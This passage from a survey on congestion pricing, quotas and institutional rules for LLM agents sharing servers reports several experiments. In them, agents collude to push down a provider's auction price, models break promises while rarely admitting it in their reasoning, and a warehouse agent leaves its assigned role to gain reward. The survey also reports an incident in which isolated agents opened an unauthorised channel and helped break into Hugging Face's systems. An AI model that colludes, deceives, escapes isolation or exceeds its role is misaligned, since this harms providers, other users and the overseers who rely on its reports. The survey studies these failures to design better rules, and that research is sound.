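Pigou also discussed two roads between the same towns. In a modern version of the example, 100 drivers choose between a wide road that always takes 60 minutes and a narrow one that takes 0.6 minutes times the number of drivers on it. If everyone takes the narrow road, each trip takes 60 minutes, for a total of 6,000, and nobody gains by switching. If half of them took the wide road, the others would need only 30 minutes, and the total would fall to 4,500. The ratio of the two totals, called the price of anarchy, is 4/3.

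A *marginal-cost toll* charges each driver for the delay they cause the others. With n drivers on the narrow road, each adds 0.6 minutes to every other driver's trip, so the toll is worth 0.6(n − 1) minutes.

| Drivers on the narrow road | Minutes per trip there | Toll | Trip plus toll | Total driving time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 60.0 | 59.4 | 119.4 | 6,000 |
| 75 | 45.0 | 44.4 | 89.4 | 4,875 |
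| 51 | 30.6 | 30.0 | 60.6 | 4,501 |
| 50 | 30.0 | 29.4 | 59.4 | 4,500 |

Drivers leave the narrow road as long as the trip time plus the toll, measured in minutes, exceeds 60 minutes. They stop leaving when 50 drivers remain, so the toll removes the entire loss.

The drivers gain almost nothing, though. Those on the wide road still need 60 minutes, and those on the narrow one spend the equivalent of 59.4 minutes in travel time and toll. Whoever collects the toll receives the equivalent of 1,470 of the 1,500 minutes saved. If a provider charged its customers' agents this way, the customers would benefit only if it returned the money, for example by lowering a basic fee that doesn't depend on when or how much they use the service.

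### When a toll makes matters worse

Marginal-cost tolls lead to the best outcome when each user has a negligible effect on congestion, an assumption stated in *In Congestion Games, Taxes Achieve Optimal Approximation* (2021). With a few large users, the tolls can do harm. In *Optimal Taxes in Atomic Congestion Games*, Paccagnan, Chandan and colleagues (2019) give an example with two users in which the toll raises the cost of the worst equilibrium from 2 to 6.

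We can reproduce those totals with six servers that each take one minute per user. Agent 1 needs either server A alone or servers B, C and D. Agent 2 needs either server B alone or servers A, E and F. It would be best for each agent to use its single server. Suppose each starts with its three-server option.

| Step | Agent 1 waits | Agent 2 waits | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both use three servers | 3 | 3 | 6 |
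| Agent 1 moves to A | 2 | 4 | 6 |
| Agent 2 moves to B | 1 | 1 | 2 |

Without a toll, agent 1 moves because it saves a minute, and agent 2 then moves as well. But agent 1's move delays agent 2 by a minute, and a marginal-cost toll charges agent 1 for that delay. The charge cancels agent 1's saving, so it has no reason to move. The same applies to agent 2, so both stay where they are. A high social weight trapped Milchtaich's two agents in much the same way.

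Paccagnan and colleagues computed the price of anarchy for the worst game of each kind, and looked for tolls that do better.

| How delay grows with use | No toll | Marginal-cost toll | Best fixed toll | Best toll that varies with load |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linearly | 2.50 | 3.00 | 2.15 | 2.01 |
| With the square | 9.58 | 13.00 | 5.33 | 5.10 |
| With the cube | 41.54 | 57.36 | 18.36 | 15.55 |

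A provider can calculate the tolls in the last two columns knowing only how each server's own delay grows with use. For example, if the delay is ax² + bx + c for x users, the best fixed toll is 3a. Tolls that also use information about every other server and user lower the ratio to 2, 5 and 15, which is hardly better. If a server's delay doesn't rise too steeply, a fixed toll achieves most of the improvement, and customers can plan around it.

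These ratios are guarantees for the worst possible game, so a marginal-cost toll may still work well in a particular system. The toll always makes the best outcome an equilibrium, so agents that start there will stay. Paccagnan and colleagues cite a proof that the toll becomes optimal as more and more users join a fixed network. However, when each job needs only one server, the servers are identical and each job can run only on some of them, the worst ratio is 2.01 without a toll, and no local toll can lower it.

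### What the charger has to know

A provider that wants to charge for harm has to estimate it, and close to capacity the harm changes quickly. In a standard queueing model, requests arrive at random at a rate of λ per second and a server can handle μ per second. A request then takes 1/(μ − λ) seconds on average, and it delays other requests by a total of λ/(μ − λ)² seconds. With μ = 10, this gives:

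| Requests per second | Average time per request (seconds) | Delay an extra request causes others (seconds) |
|---|---|---|
| 5.0 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| 8.0 | 0.5 | 2 |
| 9.0 | 1.0 | 9 |
| 9.5 | 2.0 | 38 |

From the first row to the last, the load less than doubles, but the right charge rises 190-fold. A price based on average load would therefore be far too low at busy times and too high at quiet times.

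*Congestion-Aware Adaptive Routing for LLM Classification* (2026) applies this principle to a system that sends classification jobs to several language models. It adds a congestion price to the cost of querying each model, equal to the extra waiting cost that more traffic would cause across the whole system. Once the prices are right, the cheapest route for each type of job can be chosen independently. If several routes cost the same, the choice among them may have to be random to keep the loads right. So even when prices make two servers equally attractive, identical agents, like those in the two-server experiments, might all pick the same one.

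The sole owner of a routing system can know how much a delay harms each job. A provider with thousands of customers doesn't know this, and customers have reason to exaggerate if they think it will get them served sooner. *Token Economics for LLM Agents* describes a partial solution in which the provider offers a menu of prices and waiting times. Customers who can't wait pay more for a shorter wait, and nobody has to state what an hour is worth to them.

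The provider must also be able to tell which agent caused the harm. *Soft-Label Governance for Distributional Safety in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) proposes auditing agents' transactions at random and multiplying the penalty for violations that are detected. In the five-agent game, a provider that detected one excess unit in ten would have to charge 12.8 for each detected unit to keep the expected charge at 1.28. An agent might not have that much. The same proposal requires each agent to leave a deposit from which the system can take penalties.

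Operators also differ in what they can pay. A charge of 1.28 deters an agent whose operator values the extra unit at 1. A richer operator may value the same unit at 5 only because money is less scarce for it, so its agent will pay. Capacity then goes to whoever pays most, even if another user's job is more urgent. A provider could avoid this by charging in credits and giving every operator the same number of them.

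### What AI providers charge

Prices for AI services mostly don't change with the current load. Zhu (2026), in *Spot Markets for AI Inference*, examined prices from 31 October 2026 on a large model router, a service that passes requests to many providers. The median price for batch jobs and for "flex" service, which may be slower or unavailable at busy times, was half the standard rate. Priority service cost twice the standard rate. These ratios stay the same whether the provider's processors are idle or full, and providers ration batch service with rate limits and queues.

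The Chinese developer DeepSeek has charged more at busy times of day since August 2026. Rai (2026), in *DeepSeek increases prices for AI services by multiple times*, reports that the price of a million tokens rose from $0.28 to $1.32 in peak hours and to half that at other times. According to TechNode's *DeepSeek to introduce peak and off-peak pricing for its API* (2026), the peak hours are 9 a.m. to noon and 2 to 6 p.m. during the Beijing working day. Journal du Net's *Le prix de votre IA dépend maintenant de l'heure qu'il est* (2026) notes that these hours split the French working day in two.

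This gives operators a reason to postpone work that can wait. But the price depends on the time of day, so agents pay only the off-peak rate during a sudden rush late in the evening. Agents that all know the timetable might also start their postponed jobs at exactly noon or 6 p.m. and create a new peak. The change isn't purely a charge for congestion, since even the off-peak price is more than twice the old one. Competition also affects prices. Jiang (2026) reported in *DeepSeek bucks China’s AI price war with peak-hour surcharges for API services* that a permanent 75% discount from DeepSeek had set off a price war in May.

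Zhu simulated a price that does follow load. A provider with 512 processors sells fast service at a fixed price. It sells spare capacity to customers whose work only has to meet a deadline, at a *spot price* that it can change every 15 minutes. The most profitable spot price is halfway between the price of fast service and the cost of the capacity the work uses. If fast service costs $10 and the processors are idle, that cost is close to zero and the best spot price is about $5, which matches the discount providers offer today. If other customers are competing for the processors and the cost is $6, the best spot price is $8.

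Over a simulated week, this raised profit by 7.4% compared with a fixed half-price discount, and customers for spare capacity were better off too. The provider kept its promised speed for fast service through a sudden surge in demand and a cut in its power supply. The gain came mainly from the prices on ordinary days, but mainly from moving processors and power between models during those two events.

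A Pigouvian charge would be lower than this spot price because it would cover only the cost of the capacity. In the two cases above, it would be about $0 and $6 instead of $5 and $8. A profit-maximising provider therefore turns away some flexible work that would have delayed nobody. The simulated buyers were also not language-model agents, so the simulation doesn't show how such agents would respond.

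### A penalty in words, in a score or in money

A penalty can reach an agent in three forms:

- A penalty *in the prompt* is a statement that overuse has a cost. It works only if the model acts on it.
- A penalty *in a score* is a number that a program subtracts from the agent's result. It has an effect if the score is used to train the agent or select its actions, or if the agent tries to maximise it.
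- A penalty *in money or quota* reduces a real balance. The server can refuse requests once the balance is empty, even if the agent ignores the price, and the operator sees the bill and can change the agent.

Penalties written in the prompt are the weakest kind. Huang and colleagues found that warning agents not to collude, or telling them to behave fairly, was often not enough when they still gained from exploiting the others and nothing in the environment prevented it.

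*LLM-augmented empirical game theoretic simulation for social-ecological systems* (2025) compared a tax with instructing the model to be balanced or altruistic, in a simulated community that can farm or fish. The tax included part of the social cost in the payoffs from which the simulation found an equilibrium. With a quarter of the cost included, the community kept both farming and fishing, and its richest and poorest households both had much more than with only the instructions. With instructions alone, or without the tax, it farmed almost exclusively. An equilibrium reflects the tax by definition, so this is evidence about the incentive, not about whether a language model would take it into account.

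Direct tests of congestion pricing on language-model agents are rare. *When Shippers Become Algorithms* (2026), which simulates a freight market, notes that two earlier simulated markets did not combine congestion pricing with a binding limit on capacity. The closest evidence comes from an auction in *Competition and Cooperation of LLM Agents in Games*. Each agent bids and pays an amount x and receives a share x/X of a capacity C, where X is the sum of all bids. The price per unit is therefore X/C, which rises with demand.

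In the two-agent version, the whole capacity is worth 2 to each agent. In equilibrium, each bids 0.5, gets half the capacity and keeps a profit of 0.5. Agents told to maximise their profit in the current round ended up close to this. Other agents were told in their prompt that everyone would save money if all bids fell together, and they cut their bids, in one run to 0.1 and 0.2. If both bid 0.1, each still gets half the capacity but keeps a profit of 0.9.

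The two agents are cooperating, as the paper says, but they are also colluding against the provider, whose revenue falls from 1.0 to 0.2 and whose price no longer reflects how much they want the capacity. Larger groups colluded this way only when agents could see one another's bids. When they saw only the total, they didn't get close to the best joint outcome, so a provider that wants its prices to reflect demand has a reason to keep individual bids secret.

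Agents can also make the price less effective without colluding, if they anticipate how their bids affect it. Suppose the capacity is worth 2 to one agent and 1 to the other. Giving it all to the first agent would maximize the total value, but in equilibrium that agent gets only two thirds, because it bids less to keep the price down. The total value is then 1.67 instead of 2. In general, this effect can leave the total value up to a quarter below the maximum.

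### Agents that punish one another

If no provider sets a charge, agents could impose penalties themselves. Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Corrupted by Reasoning*, tested this on groups of seven agents over 15 rounds. Each agent received 20 tokens per round and could put any number into a common fund, which was multiplied by 1.6 and divided equally. When all seven were in the same fund, an agent that kept a token gained 0.77 tokens, while the other six lost a total of 1.37.

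Before contributing, each agent chooses between a group without sanctions and one with them. In the group with sanctions, an agent can spend one token to give another agent one token or to take three away from it. A free rider gains 15.4 tokens by contributing nothing instead of 20, so six punishments, one from each of the others, would be enough to deter it. The prompts don't tell the agents what to aim for. The table shows results for models with five runs each, and for people in an earlier experiment.

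| | Average contribution (of 20) | Choices of the group with sanctions (%) | Punishments per reward | Free riders (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 18.3 | 93 | 1.66 | – |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 18.7 | 100 | 0.06 | 0 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 14.9 | 59 | 0.50 | 0 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 14.3 | 98 | 0.05 | 0 |
| GPT-4o | 13.7 | 98 | 0.00 | 0 |
| o3-mini, medium reasoning | 11.1 | 100 | 0.71 | 0 |
| o3-mini, low reasoning | 9.3 | 43 | 0.22 | 7 |
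| o1-mini | 5.4 | 28 | 0.60 | 69 |

Every model rewarded more often than it punished, whereas people punished more often than they rewarded. Rewarding has an advantage, because a reward only moves a token from one agent to another, while a punishment removes four from the group's total. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues emphasise that the reasoning models contributed less and that o1-mini often explained its free-riding as the way to maximise its own payoff.

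The experiment can't show whether sanctions raised contributions, because the agents chose their own group, and an agent inclined to contribute may also prefer a group with sanctions. GPT-4o contributed more than two thirds of its tokens with almost no punishment, while o3-mini with medium reasoning always joined the group with sanctions and punished others far more often, but contributed less.

*LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games* (Teo, 2026) tested six sizes of an older model, Qwen 2.5, in a similar game with and without punishment. Agents played in groups of four, and punishment again cost one token for every three removed. The option to punish raises people's contributions in the final round by about 12 tokens out of 20, but it lowered the Qwen agents' contributions by 0.25 to 2.32 tokens.

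Some models punished the wrong agents. With the 1.5-, 7- and 14-billion-parameter models, agents that contributed more received more punishment. This can't fully explain why contributions fell, since they fell most with the 3-billion model, whose punishments were unrelated to what the target had contributed. Teo also called the same sanction a "fee", a "deduction", "points" or a "punishment". With the 7-billion model, agents contributed 16.0 tokens under "fee" and 12.6 under "punishment", but with the 14-billion model they contributed 7.7 and 10.7. The program counted any punishment it couldn't read as zero, so the agents may have punished more than was recorded.

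Agents don't seem to choose this kind of enforcement on their own either. In *Internal vs. External* (2026), groups of agents wrote their own rules in 30 runs. They often proposed penalties imposed by an overseer or the system, but never ones that an agent would pay to impose on another. Central enforcement seems better for shared infrastructure, because a server that records each agent's load can charge the right agent, and no agent has to give up its own tokens to enforce the rule.

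### A fee for jumping the queue

Huang and colleagues also tested a fee in their graphics-processor experiment, in which agents A and C tended to move each other to the front of the queue until the cheap hours were gone and a third agent, B, couldn't finish. Each job has a six-hour first stage and a four-hour second stage. Agents start with $180 and earn $500 for finishing the first stage. The processor costs $30 an hour for the first 20 hours and $150 an hour after that, when no agent can afford either stage.

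Those promotions were free. When each one cost $80, the alliance lasted only until A had finished its job, because A then had nothing to gain by paying for C. Huang and colleagues report fewer cases of monopolisation with the fee, but their experiment had only six trials.

They count a run as monopolised if some of the agents use up all the cheap hours and another can't finish. The table applies their rules to the typical order of work in each condition, and to a queue in which nobody can promote anyone.

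| Condition | Order of work in the cheap hours | Cheap hours used | First stages finished | Whole jobs finished |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No promotion | A, B, C | 18 | 3 | 0 |
| Free promotion | A, C, A, C | 20 | 2 | 2 |
| $80 per promotion | A, C, A | 16 | 2 | 1 |

The fee broke up the alliance without helping B. When A finished, four cheap hours remained, but B's first stage needed six. C lost its second stage as well, so the group completed one job instead of two. Monopolisation became rarer by the paper's definition because some cheap hours went unused.

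The $80 fee was also unrelated to the harm. When A promoted C, it only delayed B, which could still have finished its first stage in time. When C then promoted A, B lost its chance to earn $500 for $180 of computing time, a loss of $320. A Pigouvian charge would have been much higher for promoting A than for promoting C, and would not have been $80 in either case.

### A penalty for waiting

In another experiment, Huang and colleagues included a penalty in the score. One agent, the Picker, takes goods from the shelves of a simulated warehouse, and another, the Packer, ships them. Each finished operation adds 10 points, and each idle second subtracts 0.1. The Packer works faster than the Picker, so it often has nothing to pack. Its role is to pack, but the program also lets it pick.

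With Gemini 2.5 Flash, the Packer took over picking in nine of ten runs, four times from the start and five times at the second task. With GPT-4o-mini, it never did, even when its score fell to −18.8. Huang and colleagues suggest that the more capable model pursued the reward more actively. They also suggest that the Packer might have kept to its role without the penalty, but they did not test this. Picking also earned 10 points, as many as the Packer would lose by waiting 100 seconds, so it had a reason to pick even without the penalty.

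They counted only whether the Packer left its role, not whether the warehouse shipped fewer goods as a result. The penalty was also for idleness, which did no harm in itself because an idle Packer doesn't slow the Picker down. On a shared server, a penalty for idle time would encourage agents to send requests they don't need, whereas a charge for load above capacity would not penalize agents for waiting.

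## What if some agents ignore the collective objective?

A social weight, a team reward or a prompt instruction affects only the agents whose operators adopt it, whereas a provider's charge applies to every agent that uses its service. Reid and colleagues distinguish deployments governed by one organisation, deployments where several organisations agree on rules for a shared environment, and deployments where agents meet on public infrastructure with no central authority. Only in the first case can one operator give every agent the same objective. Tewolde adds in *A Science of Cooperation Infrastructure* that in an open system, an instruction to sacrifice one's own payoff may fail under stronger pressure to optimise.

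### Groups that mix Collective and Selfish agents

Willis and colleagues measured how much damage agents without a collective objective do. They had three models (Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite and GPT-5.4 Mini) write strategies for three games instead of playing them move by move. Each model described a strategy in words and then turned it into a program. Half the prompts asked for a Collective strategy, using the word "altruistic", "benevolent", "collective" or "prosocial", and half asked for a Selfish one, using words such as "opportunistic". Each model wrote 512 strategies of each kind for each game. Programs take little compute to run, so a group could have 4, 16, 64 or 256 members.

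A game lasts 20 rounds. In each round an agent either cooperates or doesn't, knowing only how many others cooperated in the round before. One game is the regrowing stock described at the start, in which an agent takes a restrained or a double share. The other two work as follows:

- In the *public goods game*, each agent keeps one unit or pays it into a fund. The fund doubles, and all agents get an equal share of it.
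- In the *collective risk game*, each agent keeps one unit or spends it on preventing a disaster. If at least half the group pays, every agent receives 2.

Willis and colleagues report *welfare efficiency*, which is 0% for the lowest total payoff the game allows and 100% for the highest. In the public goods game, it is the percentage of units that agents contribute.

In that game, the welfare of Claude and GPT groups collapsed when the share of Collective strategies was around 40%. A typical Collective strategy by Claude, which contributes in the first round and continues as long as at least half of the others do, helps explain the collapse. Below that level, it contributes with a probability of 70%, 40% or 25%, depending on how few others contributed. A large enough share of Selfish agents therefore makes the Collective agents often stop contributing too. Gemini groups did well even without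 any Collective strategies, because Gemini's Selfish strategies often started by cooperating.

With the regrowing stock, Claude and GPT groups that contained only Collective strategies did well at every size. Gemini groups of four did well whatever the mix of strategies, but even all-Collective Gemini groups of 64 reached an efficiency of only 50%. In this game, the word "collective" in the prompt unexpectedly led all three models to write strategies closer to the Selfish ones than to those they wrote for the other three Collective words, so an operator who asks for a collective strategy may not get one.

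The collective risk game shows that a group can also cooperate too much. For a group of four, the rules give these totals:

| Agents that pay | Total payoff | Welfare efficiency |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4 | 14% |
| 1 | 3 | 0% |
| 2 | 10 | 100% |
| 3 | 9 | 86% |
| 4 | 8 | 71% |

In a group of four, two payments prevent the disaster, and any more are wasted. Collective strategies often paid anyway. When Willis and colleagues tested them against every possible history of a short game, GPT's Collective strategies paid in 91% of their decisions. Welfare was therefore highest when only about half the strategies were Collective. For a good result, Claude needed about 40% of strategies to be Collective, GPT 45% and Gemini 50%. Still, paying too much does less harm than paying too little. The group loses 29% of its efficiency if it makes two unnecessary payments, but it loses everything if it is one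 payment short.

### When users copy successful peers

So far the mix of agents was fixed. Willis and colleagues then let 512 simulated users change their choice of model and instruction. In each generation, every user's agent plays at least four games in randomly formed groups. Each user then compares results with one other user, picked at random, and copies that user's model and instruction with probability

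1/(1 + e^(−d)),

where d is how much more the other user earned, on a scale from 0 to 1. Occasionally a user switches at random. The table shows averages over the last 100 of 2,000 generations.

| Game | Efficiency, groups of 4 | Collective users | Efficiency, groups of 64 | Collective users |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public goods | 65% | 40% | 4% | 11% |
| Collective risk | 57% | 18% | 23% | 9% |
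| Regrowing stock | 91% | 56% | 15% | 19% |

The 23% for collective risk is worse than it looks. In a group of 64 where nobody ever pays, the efficiency is already 24%.

Group size matters partly because it changes how much an agent benefits from its own restraint. In the public goods game, an agent in a group of four gets back 0.50 of each unit it contributes to the fund, but in a group of 64 it gets back only 0.03. With the regrowing stock, a single greedy agent in a group of four lowers the next round's full stock by 16%, so it is soon affected by the damage, compared with 0.8% in a group of 64.

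Chance also helps Collective agents in small groups. If half the population is Collective, one in 16 random groups of four contains only Collective agents. These groups earn well, and other users copy them. A random group of 64 almost never contains only Collective agents. Nearly every large group resembles the whole population, so its Selfish members usually earn more than its Collective ones, and users copy the Selfish ones. In the collective risk game, Collective agents are at a disadvantage even in small groups, because an agent that refuses an unnecessary payment earns more without harming anyone.

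The model assumes that users know which assistant their peers use, what they told it and how well it did. It leaves out brand loyalty and switching costs. Users also can't choose whom they share a resource with or exclude anyone, as real communities often can. Each comparison has only a weak effect, so the result builds up over many generations. Even with the largest possible difference in earnings, a user copies the more successful peer 73% of the time and the less successful one 27% of the time. Willis and colleagues present this result as the direction in which imitation pushes users, not as a forecast.

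Efficiency in large groups stayed low whether imitation was stronger or weaker. When differences in earnings counted four times as much, efficiency in groups of 64 was 1%, 24% and 8% in the three games. When they counted a quarter as much, it was 19%, 26% and 24%. In groups of four, stronger imitation cut the share of Collective users in the stock game from 56% to 12%, yet efficiency rose from 91% to 94%. Most users had switched to Gemini with a Selfish instruction, and its strategies happen to preserve the stock in small groups. The number of operators who adopt a collective objective is therefore a poor measure of how safe a resource is.

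### Promises without a penalty

The agents in these games could not communicate. Announcing how much they intended to take would let the others plan around it, but only if the announcements were reliable. *Cheap Talk, Empty Promise* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tests that reliability with nine models and six games, including a fishery and a version of the El Farol problem. The prompt includes what the agent has publicly promised to do and what the others have promised. The agent then chooses its real action in private, with the goal of maximising its own payout and no penalty for breaking its promise.

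On average, the models broke 56.6% of their promises. An agent that ignored its promises completely would break 66.7%. The experiment covers every possible promise equally, so this agent would break 1/2 of its promises in the three games with two options and 5/6 in the three games with six. GPT-5-mini broke exactly 66.7%, with groups of three, four and five. GPT-5 broke 63.9% and Claude Sonnet 4.5 broke 56.6%. Only the small Qwen3-30B, which broke 29.4%, kept its promises much more often than an agent that ignored them would.

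When the models could gain by breaking a promise, they did so in 38.4% of the cases where it harmed the group and 72.9% of the cases where it did not. Most models rarely mentioned in their written reasoning that they were breaking a promise, so an operator who searches that reasoning for signs of deceit would miss most of the broken promises.

Shi and colleagues assigned the models' promises, so a model may have had little reason to treat them as its own. The researchers expect that models would also break promises they had chosen, but did not test this. Each game also lasted only one round, so a broken promise could not damage later cooperation.

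### Four ways to make cooperation pay

If promises alone don't bind agents, the people who run a shared environment can change its rules so that cooperation serves each agent's own objective. *CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared four ways of doing this. It used six models, each told to maximise its own points, and four games for two or three players.

The simplest game is the *prisoner's dilemma*. Each of two agents can give up 1 point so that the other gains 2. Both end up 1 point ahead if both do it, but each would rather receive without giving. The four mechanisms change this choice in different ways:

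- **Repetition.** After each round, the same pair plays again with a probability of 80%. Refusing saves 1 point now. If the partner then refuses for good, it costs 1 point in each later round, and there are four of those on average.
- **Reputation.** Agents get a new partner every round and see what that partner did in its last three rounds. A fuller version also shows how the partner's earlier partners had behaved.
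- **Mediation.** Agents may let a mediator with a publicly known plan decide for them. It could cooperate for both agents if both delegate, and refuse on behalf of an agent that delegates alone. Delegating then never earns less than refusing.
- **Contracts.** Agents agree on payments that depend on what each does. If an agent that refuses owes the other 2 points, it pays 2 to save 1.

The agents themselves proposed the mediators and contracts and voted on them. In the table, 0 is the payoff when everyone refuses to cooperate and 1 is the payoff when everyone cooperates. The last column shows results for a simulated population in which the more successful models become more common.

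| Mechanism | Average payoff | After selection |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.072 | 0.021 |
| Reputation, fuller version | 0.227 | – |
| Reputation | 0.321 | – |
| Repetition | 0.587 | 0.992 |
| Mediation | 0.695 | 1.000 |
| Contracts | 0.801 | 0.999 |

Selection worked against cooperation in the large groups that Willis and colleagues simulated. But here it favoured cooperation once a mechanism was in place, because a model that cooperates under a good contract also earns more.

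The reputation results give little reason to hope that agents will police one another. The models cooperated less with a partner that had cooperated in the previous round than with one that had no record. Tewolde suggests that the extra history may have been clutter, and notes that the agents had no way to agree on how to interpret it.

The high score for repetition may not carry over to a busy API. The games by Willis and colleagues were also repeated, but cooperation collapsed in groups of 64. An agent with one partner can stop cooperating when its partner does, but an agent in a large anonymous group can't withhold cooperation from a free-rider without withholding it from everyone. The agents in those games also knew which round was the last, which gave them a reason to stop cooperating at the end.

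The weakness of contracts is that somebody has to observe what each agent does and collect the payments. Contracts can also divide the benefits unevenly. Gemini 3 Flash without reasoning averaged 1.138 under contracts, more than it would earn if everyone simply cooperated, while GPT-4o averaged 0.450. Tewolde and colleagues prove that all the mechanisms except the simpler form of reputation can support full cooperation among rational agents. Where the game repeats, this requires a high enough chance of further rounds. But universal non-cooperation also remains an equilibrium. The researchers also warn that agents could use the same mechanisms to collude against outsiders.

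### Quotas, admission limits and fair queueing

A server can limit agents' use without their cooperation by refusing or delaying their requests. A *quota* caps what one user can take in a period. An *admission limit* caps the total work the server accepts at once from all users, and the server makes the rest wait or returns an error. With *fair queueing*, the server keeps a separate queue for each user and takes a small piece of work from each in turn. Users that need less than an equal share get all they need, and the others divide what remains.

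Suppose a server has a capacity of 20 units and five agents request 2, 3, 5, 8 and 12, for a total of 30. The table compares four rules. The proportional cut gives every agent two thirds of its request. The results for the admission limit are for the case where the largest requests arrive first.

| Request | Quota of 4 each | Proportional cut | Admission limit | Fair queueing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
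| 2 | 2 | 1.3 | 0 | 2 |
| 3 | 3 | 2.0 | 0 | 3 |
| 5 | 4 | 3.3 | 0 | 5 |
| 8 | 4 | 5.3 | 8 | 5 |
| 12 | 4 | 8.0 | 12 | 5 |
| Total | 17 | 20.0 | 20 | 20 |

All four rules prevent overload, but they treat a greedy agent differently. If the last agent asks for 40 units instead of 12, the proportional cut gives it 13.8 instead of 8, and the others get less. Fair queueing still gives it 5, so it gains nothing by exaggerating, and the other four agents don't have to trust it or know its objective. The admission limit protects the server but not the smaller users, who may find the server full.

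Quotas and fair queueing depend on what the server counts as one user. If it gives every agent an equal turn, an operator can gain by running more agents. Suppose five operators run one agent each, all want as much as they can get, and each receives 4 units. If one of them starts five more copies, it has six of the ten agents and receives 12 units. The limit therefore has to apply to the operator or the account. A public website whose visitors don't log in can't easily do this, because it can identify them only by network address, and a crawler can use many addresses.

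Refusing requests also takes some work. If agents resend rejected requests immediately, the server may spend much of its time rejecting them again. Agents that slow down after an error reduce this work, and the internet has relied on such behaviour for decades.

### The precedent of TCP

Most internet traffic has long used TCP (the Transmission Control Protocol), which splits data into packets and resends any that get lost. In the 1980s, senders responded to a crowded network by resending packets, which crowded it further. The computer scientist Van Jacobson reported that in October 1986 the flow of data between two nearby sites in Berkeley fell from 32,000 bits per second to 40.

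The remedy, *congestion control*, was to make the sending software limit its own rate. In its classic form, a sender raises its rate a little at a time while its packets arrive, and halves the rate when one goes missing. Suppose two senders share a capacity of 20, and one sends 16 units while the other sends 4. When a packet is lost, they drop to 8 and 2. They then each add one unit at a time until they reach 13 and 7, lose another packet and drop to 6.5 and 3.5. Raising both rates equally leaves the gap between them unchanged, but each halving cuts the gap in half, from 12 to 6 to 3. The senders approach equal shares without any information about the capacity or each other's rate.

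Operators could build the same rule into the software through which an agent calls its tools. The agent would then slow down after an error, whatever its objective and however well its model reasons. The scheduling program that Agyemang and colleagues placed between coding agents and an API does something similar for a single operator. TCP spread widely because it came with the operating system, so most people used it without deciding to. Willis and colleagues suggest testing comparable defaults for agents, in which the developer's instructions take group welfare into account.

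But nothing in TCP forces a sender to slow down. Some programs use other protocols and keep sending at a fixed rate. If one of five senders transmits 12 units regardless of losses, the other four keep reducing their rates until they fit into the remaining 8, about 2 each. The first sender then gets six times as much as each of the others. A program can also open several TCP connections and get a share for each, just as an operator can run extra copies of an agent.

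Fair queueing removes much of this advantage. If five senders share a capacity of 20 units and each wants more than 4, the sender that transmits 12 gets only 4 through. Restraint and enforcement are most useful together, because enforcement keeps agents from losing out when they hold back, and their restraint means the server spends less time processing requests it will refuse.

### The case for institutions, and what they cost

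Several works from 2026 argue that AI safety research should pay more attention to such rules. *Institutional AI* proposes to extend alignment from the single model to the whole system, including the agents' roles, their incentives and what others can observe of their behaviour. Huang, Truong and colleagues make a similar case in *Multi-Agent AI Systems Need Institutional Design, Not Just Model-Level Alignment*, on the grounds that individually aligned agents can still overuse finite resources.

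*Designing Institutions for Autonomous AI* (Törnberg, 2026) gives the most detailed version of this argument. The same agents can produce very different results under different rules, so Törnberg wants researchers to compare matched groups under alternative rules. Rules made for people may not work unchanged for agents, because a person who cheats has a reputation to lose, while an operator can replace a distrusted agent with a fresh copy. Törnberg concludes that responsibility has to rest with identifiable people or organisations, supported by records of what their agents did.

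Scientific reviewers' time is scarce, and AI agents can easily exhaust it. Under one of Törnberg's proposals, operators would earn credits when their agents review papers and spend credits when their agents submit them. The more reviewing a submission requires, the more credits the operator would spend. This links the use of reviewers' time to contributing reviews, although Törnberg expects some operators to respond with superficial reviews or by colluding.

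A formal rule also has little effect if agents can get around it. Törnberg cites a July 2026 incident in which about 1,200 OpenAI agents that were supposed to work in isolation found an unauthorised channel. They exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files and developed their own conventions. About 700 of them helped break into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

Agents can sometimes write useful rules themselves. In the harsh fishery described earlier, Rehm let agents propose binding rules and vote on them. When fish were plentiful, this raised the share of runs in which all five agents survived by 22.5 percentage points, but the advantage disappeared when the lake could no longer feed all five.

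Enforcement has drawbacks, including idle capacity. Suppose five agents share a server with a capacity of 20 units, and each independently needs 8 units half the time and nothing otherwise. Average demand is 20 units, equal to capacity. With a quota of 4 units per agent, the server delivers only 10 units on average, because on average half the quotas are unused. Fair queueing without fixed quotas would deliver an average of 16.25.

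Rigid rules can also block useful work. Madmon and Tennenholtz, in *Agentic AI Design Should be Mediated to Promote Social Welfare*, treat the choice of which agent to deploy as a game in its own right. In their example, two companies choose agents to bargain over a contract, and one company can add a tool that looks up market prices. If the platform bans the tool, combined welfare rises from 7.80 to 8.47, but only the company that never had the tool benefits. It gains 0.72, while the other ends up 0.05 worse off. Madmon and Tennenholtz also warn that banning legitimate tools can stifle innovation, reduce efficiency and encourage people to find ways around the bans.

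Whoever decides on such a ban gains power over everyone who depends on the resource. A provider that sells access to a model and also runs its own agents on it could set quotas that favour those agents, and call them protection against overload. *Bosses, Kings, and the Commons* introduces a simulation of an extreme case, in which one agent has the right to take everything left in a shared pool. Törnberg recommends that those in authority record their decisions and the reasons for them, and that users be able to appeal to someone independent. For a shared server, that would mean publishing the limits and logging whose requests it refused, so that customers could check whether the provider's own agents are subject to the same limits.

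## Whose welfare should the collective objective count?

Most of the remedies so far aim to raise W, the sum of the agents' payoffs, which does not depend on how those payoffs are divided. In the El Farol experiment, the difference reward brought total welfare close to its maximum, but only 36 of 168 agents had a pleasant evening. A server's rules also favour some users, since fair queueing helps those with small requests and a price helps those with the most money. Anyone who writes a collective objective therefore has to choose whose results to include and how to combine them.

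### Judging a division of twenty units

Suppose five agents share 20 units of capacity, and each agent's result is the number of units it gets. The table compares three divisions.

| Measure | 4, 4, 4, 4, 4 | 8, 6, 2, 2, 2 | 3, 3, 3, 3, 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total | 20 | 20 | 15 |
| Worst-off agent's result | 4 | 2 | 3 |
| Sum of square roots | 10.00 | 9.52 | 8.66 |
| Product of the results | 1,024 | 384 | 243 |
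| Load within the limit of 20 | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The first two divisions have the same total. The sum of square roots distinguishes them because each further unit adds less to an agent's score. Going from 2 units to 4 adds 0.59, while going from 6 to 8 adds 0.38.

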